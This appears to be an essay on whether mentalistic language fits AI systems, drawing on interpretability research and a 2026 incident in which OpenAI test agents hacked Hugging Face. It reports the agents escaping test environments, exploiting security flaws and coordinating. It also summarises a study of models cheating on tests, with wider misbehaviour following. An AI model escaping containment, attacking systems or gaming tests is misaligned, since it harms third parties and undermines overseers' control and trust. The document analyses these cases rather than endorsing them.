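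On the functional-history account, the states can't have acquired the function of tracking discs on a table, because a program generated the training games and nobody touched a disc. At most, their function is to track positions in the game. If the friend keeps using the network to follow real games, its states might also come to be about real discs, but that meaning would depend on the friend. We could also use the network for a game with the same structure about two armies capturing towns.

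### A feature called "Golden Gate Bridge"

Large language models learn from text and pictures about the actual world, so their states have a better chance of being about things in it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that some of these states justify speaking of understanding "in a non-metaphorical, mechanistically grounded sense". They assume that understanding is mainly a matter of grasping connections, and they distinguish three kinds. In the first, conceptual understanding, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. In the second, it grasps facts that connect things to one another, and in the third, it finds a principle behind many facts.

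Their main example of the first kind comes from Templeton and colleagues, who studied the model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent activations as combinations of a small number of "features". People don't specify the features in advance, but name them afterwards by checking what activates them.

One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", and to pictures. Naming the feature after the bridge is a hypothesis, and such names can be too narrow or too broad. The feature might have responded to bridges in general, or to famous landmarks. Templeton and colleagues checked what else activated it and found that it responded strongly only to this bridge, though other bridges and landmarks in San Francisco could activate it weakly. The name "transit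 infrastructure" fits its feature more loosely, since that feature responded to trains, ferries and tunnels, but also to wormholes.

Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that this doesn't yet show that the feature is *about* the bridge, because any system that predicts text well has some states that correlate with what the text is about. So they also require the feature to affect what the model does. Claude steered every conversation toward the bridge when Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

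For the second kind of understanding, Beckmann and Queloz describe how a network could store a fact. In the simplest case, a large weight connects the feature for the bridge to a feature for being in San Francisco, so that activating one activates the other. They also argue that such methods exist alongside cruder ones in the same model, much as Othello-GPT seems to have a shortcut for the end of the game. This usefully corrects the assumption that a model as a whole either understands or merely repeats what it has seen.

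The evidence for the bridge feature is good, because the feature responds to the bridge and also makes the model talk about it. In a parasite feature, those two things would be unrelated. Sutter and colleagues speculate in *Parasite Features* that a sparse autoencoder could also combine two unrelated directions into a single feature. However, the experiment set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, far outside the model's ordinary operation, so it is weaker evidence of what the feature does at its usual strength. Removing the feature and asking ordinary questions about the bridge would better test whether the model needs the feature.

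Whether any of this is literally understanding depends heavily on the definition. SAM also matched differently worded descriptions of an event to a single pattern and connected ordering to paying. If making such connections is enough, SAM had a little understanding of restaurants, and Beckmann and Queloz would have to say that Claude has the same thing on a vastly larger scale. They could reply that SAM's programmers wrote its connections by hand, while Claude's features emerged in training. They cite Mollo and Millière's argument that training is a kind of selection, which can give a state the function of representing something and so make it possible for the state to be wrong. This fits Millikan's account and gives them a reason to treat the two systems differently, but it makes the case for understanding depend on the model's history as well as its inner structure.

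A critic like Searle could accept the whole experiment. His rule book might have a page that the man consults whenever a story mentions hamburgers, however the story words it. If someone made him consult that page for every story, all his answers would be about hamburgers, and he still wouldn't know what the symbols meant. McCarthy's reply applies here too, since the man's ignorance doesn't show that the process he carries out understands nothing. The bridge feature adds to this dispute a state inside the process that responds to one particular bridge, in words and in pictures, and that can affect the answers without anyone having to label it first.

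## A 2026 security incident described as the work of AI civilizations

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing caused a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run programs and use other computers. The incident soon led to a public argument about how to describe what the agents did.

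The description of the incident as the work of "civilizations" began on August 29 with an account in "plain English" by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His *The rise and fall of agent civilizations* (2026) described three civilizations of agents that arose one after another inside OpenAI. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) points out that the word "civilization" appears in neither of the two detailed reports on the incident, one by OpenAI and the other by the nonprofit research groups METR and Redwood Research.

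McDermott had advised programmers to replace suggestive names with codes like G0034. Patel did the opposite with two important agents in his story, naming them Philip and Alexander after the kings of Macedon, though another agent has the label PHASEONE 10841. Readers who know that Alexander conquered much of Asia with his father's army may expect something similar from the agents.

Patel didn't invent all the human terms. According to Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, the agents' own messages called the group a "collective" and a "swarm" and mentioned "sacrifice". Some of the messages were in capital letters. Semafor's *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) explains that the exchanges looked eerily like people talking because models communicate in English. The machines' output therefore supplied some of the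 labels in this case, whereas SAM's programmers and the Othello researchers had to supply the labels themselves.

In an addendum, Patel says that if he met an alien species that behaved this way, he would call it a civilization without hesitation. But aliens who wrote about sacrifice would be remarkable partly because they had never read our books. A language model has learned from a lot of human writing about soldiers and martyrs, so we would expect it to write about sacrifice whether or not anything in it resembles a soldier's resolve.

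The words could still affect what agents do. We could test this by changing a message and checking what happens next, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did with reasoning steps. If more agents stopped when told to sacrifice themselves for the collective than when told to free some memory, the idea of sacrifice would be part of the cause, and an account without it would be incomplete.

### Water on a slope

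Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, called Patel's account "dangerously misleading". Marcus (2026) reprints most of Seth's argument in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth objects to Patel's statements that agents "became giddy with excitement", "assumed" and "desperately wanted" things, and "died trying". He says agents experience nothing and were never alive. He thinks such wording distracts people from OpenAI's lax testing and containment, makes it harder to understand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights.

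Seth rejects all these phrases, but they don't all attribute the same thing to the agents. Giddiness is a feeling, so agents that feel nothing can't be giddy. Saying that an agent assumed something might mean only that it was in a state like the one Smolin and Wilder measured as a single number, which they could use to predict many of a model's answers. So even if Seth is right that agents have no experiences, he may be wrong that they assume nothing.

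Seth also compares agents, which he thinks simply follow their code, to water that "finds its way down a slope". Anyone who can see the slope knows roughly where the water will go, but OpenAI had the code and the agents still did things that Seth calls unexpected. Their behavior depended largely on weights adjusted in training, not on instructions a programmer had written.

In September the Associated Press, whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, posted that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand". Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* also reports that the AP wants journalists instead to describe a system's function and performance, and to name its makers and the people it might affect. That is good advice whatever one thinks about machine minds. The AP's list of verbs is more doubtful, because many people who are sure that chatbots don't feel are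 unsure whether they understand.

The review's columnist, Anika Collier Navaroli, mocks headlines about agents "going rogue" by comparing the agents with a child in her family. The child got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi because she remembered from an earlier vacation that the password was a last name and a room number. Nobody would describe that as escaping containment. Navaroli attributes the child's success to pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation", so her account is less dramatic than the headlines but relies just as much on mental terms.

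*AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collects angry replies to the AP from people at AI companies. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, noted that an AP film review had said the robot Optimus Prime mourns and loves. He said people use mental words all the time without meaning them literally. He is right, but readers of a film review know the robot is fictional, while readers of news about agents may not know how literally to take the wording. Dean Ball of OpenAI went further, saying that AIs "clearly think and understand", since they can solve Millennium Problems.

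Current AI systems are very capable. OpenAI says its models have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, though Landymore calls the claim controversial. Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can find and exploit security flaws without help. Seth's side also relies on these abilities, because better containment is urgent only if agents can do a lot on their own. But to conclude that a system understood a problem because it solved it, Ball needs the same assumption as Newell and Simon, that whatever behaves intelligently also understands.

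People at the same company often disagreed. Hurley (2026) notes in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* that Atoosa Kasirzadeh, also at Google DeepMind, wanted researchers to drop loaded terms such as "self-sacrificing". Shevlin, replying to a different critic of human terms, warned that "insufficient anthropomorphism" is also dangerous, because people who think of these systems as tools will expect them to be more passive and less capable than they are. Davis, in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, worries instead that human terms exaggerate the threat.

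On October 1 The New York Times published an essay by Leif Weatherby, *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They're Human* (2026). Weatherby objects when AI researchers use terms such as "cheating", because he thinks the terms rest on a misleading view of the systems, which then spreads to headlines and policy. He doesn't object to every human term. He says that his dog loves him, and he addresses a chatbot as "you" without thinking it is alive.

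### Three phrases in functional terms

Two months before the dispute, Emily Bender and Nanna Inie had published a method for avoiding such language in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026). They recommend describing a system by what people build it or use it to do, attributing actions to people rather than systems, and avoiding metaphors about thinking. They suggest replacing "answer" with "output" and "goal" with "success condition". For "AI agent", they suggest "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", but invite better ideas. They offer no substitutes for words about emotion because they say computers have no emotions.

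Three of Patel's phrases might come out like this:

| Patel's wording | Rewritten by Bender and Inie's method |
|---|---|
| "3 consecutive secret AI civilizations got started" | Over three months, OpenAI ran three large groups of probabilistic, unverified software manipulators that passed text to one another |
| They "became giddy with excitement" | Some of the text output was in capital letters |
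| Many "knowingly and strategically sacrificed themselves" | Many of the manipulators output commands that ended their own runs and helped other runs meet the success condition |

The first rewriting makes OpenAI the subject, whereas Patel says only that the civilizations "got started" and later "got wiped out". Jared Kubin, an investor whom Marcus quotes, read the technical report and says someone on the team wiped a server. The rewriting also leaves out "secret", which could mean either that the staff hadn't noticed the messages or that the agents were hiding them. Anyone who puts the word back has to choose between these very different claims.

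But "passed text to one another" is too general, since it would also be true of two fax machines. It omits the hierarchies that Patel says the agents formed. We can describe these without calling the agents a civilization, by adding that some outputs assigned tasks which other manipulators then carried out. This makes the sentence longer, as Bender and Inie warn may happen.

If we drop the word "giddy", we lose a possible explanation. Excited people tend to get careless, so if the agents had checked their work less after a discovery, "excited" might have been a useful name for their state. Capital letters alone are poor evidence of such a state, but a method with no terms for anything like emotion would make the idea hard to express.

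The third rewriting corrects a misleading suggestion in Patel's version. Nobody can revive a dead soldier, but ending an agent's run leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the same model can start another run a moment later. However, the rewriting also drops the word "knowingly". In functional terms, this word would mean that the agents ended their runs only when earlier text indicated that others would benefit. Without it, the rewriting loses a claim that researchers could test by changing the earlier text.

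Two of Bender and Inie's rules work badly for this incident. People set a "success condition", so the term can't describe an aim that an agent picks up by itself, and the incident worried people because the agents did things nobody had asked for. Bender and Inie also change "ChatGPT assisted students" to "the students used ChatGPT", which is an improvement because the students decided to use it. The same change here would produce "OpenAI used software to attack Hugging Face", which wrongly suggests that OpenAI meant to.

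*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* proposes the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy, within limits that people set. The term is easier to say than Bender and Inie's phrase and makes clear that the system acts, though "specified goals" has the same gap as "success condition". In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar agrees with Seth about Patel's tone and would prefer the dry style of an air-crash report, which can list every action of an autopilot in order without describing it as anxious.

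### What the human terms predicted

The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) defends language like Patel's in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*. He argues that we predict agents much better by treating them as human-like than by treating them as "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that merely string together likely words. He says this needn't imply anything about their inner states. We say that Amazon "wants" something even if no employee feels that desire, and that Hamlet fears acting rashly although he is only words on a page. Goedecke notes that Dennett called this approach the intentional stance.

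He also points out that "Stockfish is trying to protect its king" explains the chess program's move better than "Stockfish is multiplying floating-point numbers", but the second description is unusually unhelpful. Saying that Stockfish gives a low score to positions with an exposed king predicts the same move without saying that the program is trying to do anything. Critics of human terms should offer this kind of description for agents.

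Goedecke says that the description "broadly human-like" explains four things about the incident "out of the box": agents persuaded other agents to sacrifice themselves, agents worked on tasks that helped only the group, they divided into planners and executors, and some argued or refused to cooperate. It does, but it would also have explained the opposite behavior, since humans both cooperate and refuse to, and both form hierarchies and rebel against them. In Dennett's terms, a rule that fits every possible record doesn't make the record any shorter.

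To find out whether the human terms help, we have to look at predictions people made beforehand. Goedecke dates one to 2009 and links to an essay from that year, *Bayesians vs. Barbarians*, about how a country of unusually rational people could win a war if each of them would rather stay at home. The essay suggests that they would find a way to cooperate because all of them would be worse off otherwise. This reasoning could apply to any rational agent, including one that is nothing like a person. Goedecke adds that some sceptics were still mocking the idea of working agents in 2025, but he admits that this criticism is partly unfair, because they could have been wrong about what agents can do and right about how human-like they are.

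Other predictions were closer to what happened. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that Hugging Face, before it knew the agents were OpenAI's, said the attack matched an "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting. Anyone who had followed models' results on tests of hacking skill could have made that forecast without deciding whether models resemble people.

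A plain functional account would have predicted the incident even better with OpenAI's own records. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. Those earlier breakouts were good grounds for predicting, without any mental terms, that the models would probably break out again.

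The cooperation is harder to explain in this way. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, worries that AI systems coordinate better and much faster than humans do. If so, treating agents as human-like would have led us to expect too little of them. The agents may have coordinated well because many were presumably copies of the same model. Copies with similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs, so each can easily continue what another has begun, whereas a thousand human strangers would first have to get to know one another. Clark's newsletter also links to a post titled "The Hugging Face attack surprised me", from a blog about the risks of advanced AI, so even people who think about such agents for a living hadn't predicted everything.

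Cosma Shalizi and Henry Farrell's *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* (2026) offers a different account of why agents seem human. Its title suggests that an agent acts out stories people have already written. Goedecke anticipates this kind of reply and says that anyone who expects a parrot trained on human text to act like a human already agrees with him without realizing it. But the two accounts could predict different behavior. If agents are acting out stories, changing the story should change what they do even when the incentives stay the same. An agent whose instructions read like a war novel might sacrifice itself, while the same agent with instructions like an office manual might file a request and wait. People also respond to how others describe a situation, but they bring their own long-standing desires to it.

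Goedecke is right that human terms needn't imply inner states when a speaker uses them as he does. Later in the post, though, he argues that nobody knows whether AIs are conscious, and he recalls his earlier argument that we should avoid treating human-like things purely as tools. These are claims about what agents are or how we should treat them, and successful predictions don't support them.

### "Cheating" as a measured term

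Weatherby's main example comes from Anthropic, whose researchers compared their models with Edmund, the villain of *King Lear*. Others call Edmund base because he was born out of wedlock, and he decides to become what they call him. The researchers thought that a model that learns to cheat on one kind of task might come to treat itself as a wrongdoer and misbehave elsewhere. Weatherby asks why experts talk about computer programs "as if they had souls".

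The comparison led to a prediction that doesn't depend on souls. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic's MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to those tasks. When the researchers repeated the training with instructions that said cheating was acceptable there, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehavior largely disappeared.

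The description "it's a computer program" wouldn't have led anyone to expect this, but a more detailed functional account might have. In human writing, people who break rules in one way often break them in others, and a model that has learned this association may extend it to its own behavior unless its instructions permit the shortcut. This account doesn't require a malicious agent inside the model, but it does depend on the distinction between forbidden and permitted shortcuts, and "cheating" is the ordinary word for the forbidden kind.

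Cheating can be defined without mentioning intent. Suppose someone asks an agent to write a program that passes a set of tests, and forbids it to change the tests. If the agent changes them, it has cheated, and a second program can detect this by comparing the test files before and after. In Searle's terms, this kind of cheating is observer-relative, because the same change would be fine if the person had allowed it. But once the rule exists, it is a matter of fact whether the agent broke it.

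A tester can then count how often agents cheat. Suppose two agents each attempt the same set of tasks 1,000 times, and one cheats in 10 runs (1 percent) and the other in 600 (60 percent). These figures would be the same if the tester called them "rates of forbidden shortcuts." Someone who has to leave an agent to work unattended can use them without deciding whether either agent meant to deceive anyone.

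In ordinary speech, however, a person who breaks a rule by accident hasn't cheated. Readers may take a high rate to mean that a model is dishonest, when it might have lost track of the instructions. They may also treat the rate as a fixed trait. *Reify This* (Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht, 2026) accuses researchers who study the insides of AI models of mistaking statistical artifacts for real things, and this would be the same mistake. The rate covers only the situations the tester chose, so a model with a low rate could still cheat often in others.

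### What readers take from the words

Experiments give only limited support to both sides' assumption that wording strongly influences readers. Inie, Bender and two colleagues tested it in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024). They showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, with human-like wording for some people and functional wording for others, and asked which of two products they would trust more. Overall, people were no more likely to trust a product when the description made it sound human. The combination of product and type of human-like term seemed to matter more than human-like wording in general.

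This counts against the simple idea that human terms make people trust machines. It doesn't show whether those terms lead people to believe that machines have minds, because someone could decide that a product has wants of its own and trust it less. The descriptions were also short and about ordinary products, whereas Patel's readers followed a long story with heroes in it.

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn and colleagues (2024) varied how the system itself seemed to talk. They had 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90 use an imitation chatbot that called itself either "I" or "the system". Some people only read its answers, while others also heard a voice. Those who heard the voice found the chatbot more human-like and rated its information as more accurate. The use of "I" also raised the accuracy ratings and made the information seem less risky, but only in one of the contexts the researchers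 tested.

These results fit a hypothesis by Sheila Macrine, an education researcher. *The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) argues that our brains treat fluent conversation as a sign of a mind because, until recently, only living people were capable of it. She predicts that people will react to such signals whatever they believe about the system, much as Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy with ELIZA although she had watched him write it. Macrine reports no experiment of her own. If she is right, a newspaper that bans "understands" will have less effect than a company that changes how its chatbot talks. She recommends changing the interface instead of educating users.

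Seth's worry about responsibility is a separate matter. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher quoted by Straight Arrow, thinks that phrases like "went rogue" let a company blame its model for the company's failed experiment. Goedecke answers that if a group of overenthusiastic interns had hacked Hugging Face, we would still blame OpenAI without needing to deny that interns have minds. He is right that OpenAI's responsibility doesn't depend on whether its model has a mind, but readers don't always keep the two questions apart. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, a study prompted by the sale of a computer-generated portrait, Epstein and colleagues (2020) found that people thought of an AI system as more human-like when a description presented it as an agent instead of a tool, and that this changed how they divided the credit among the people who had worked on the picture.
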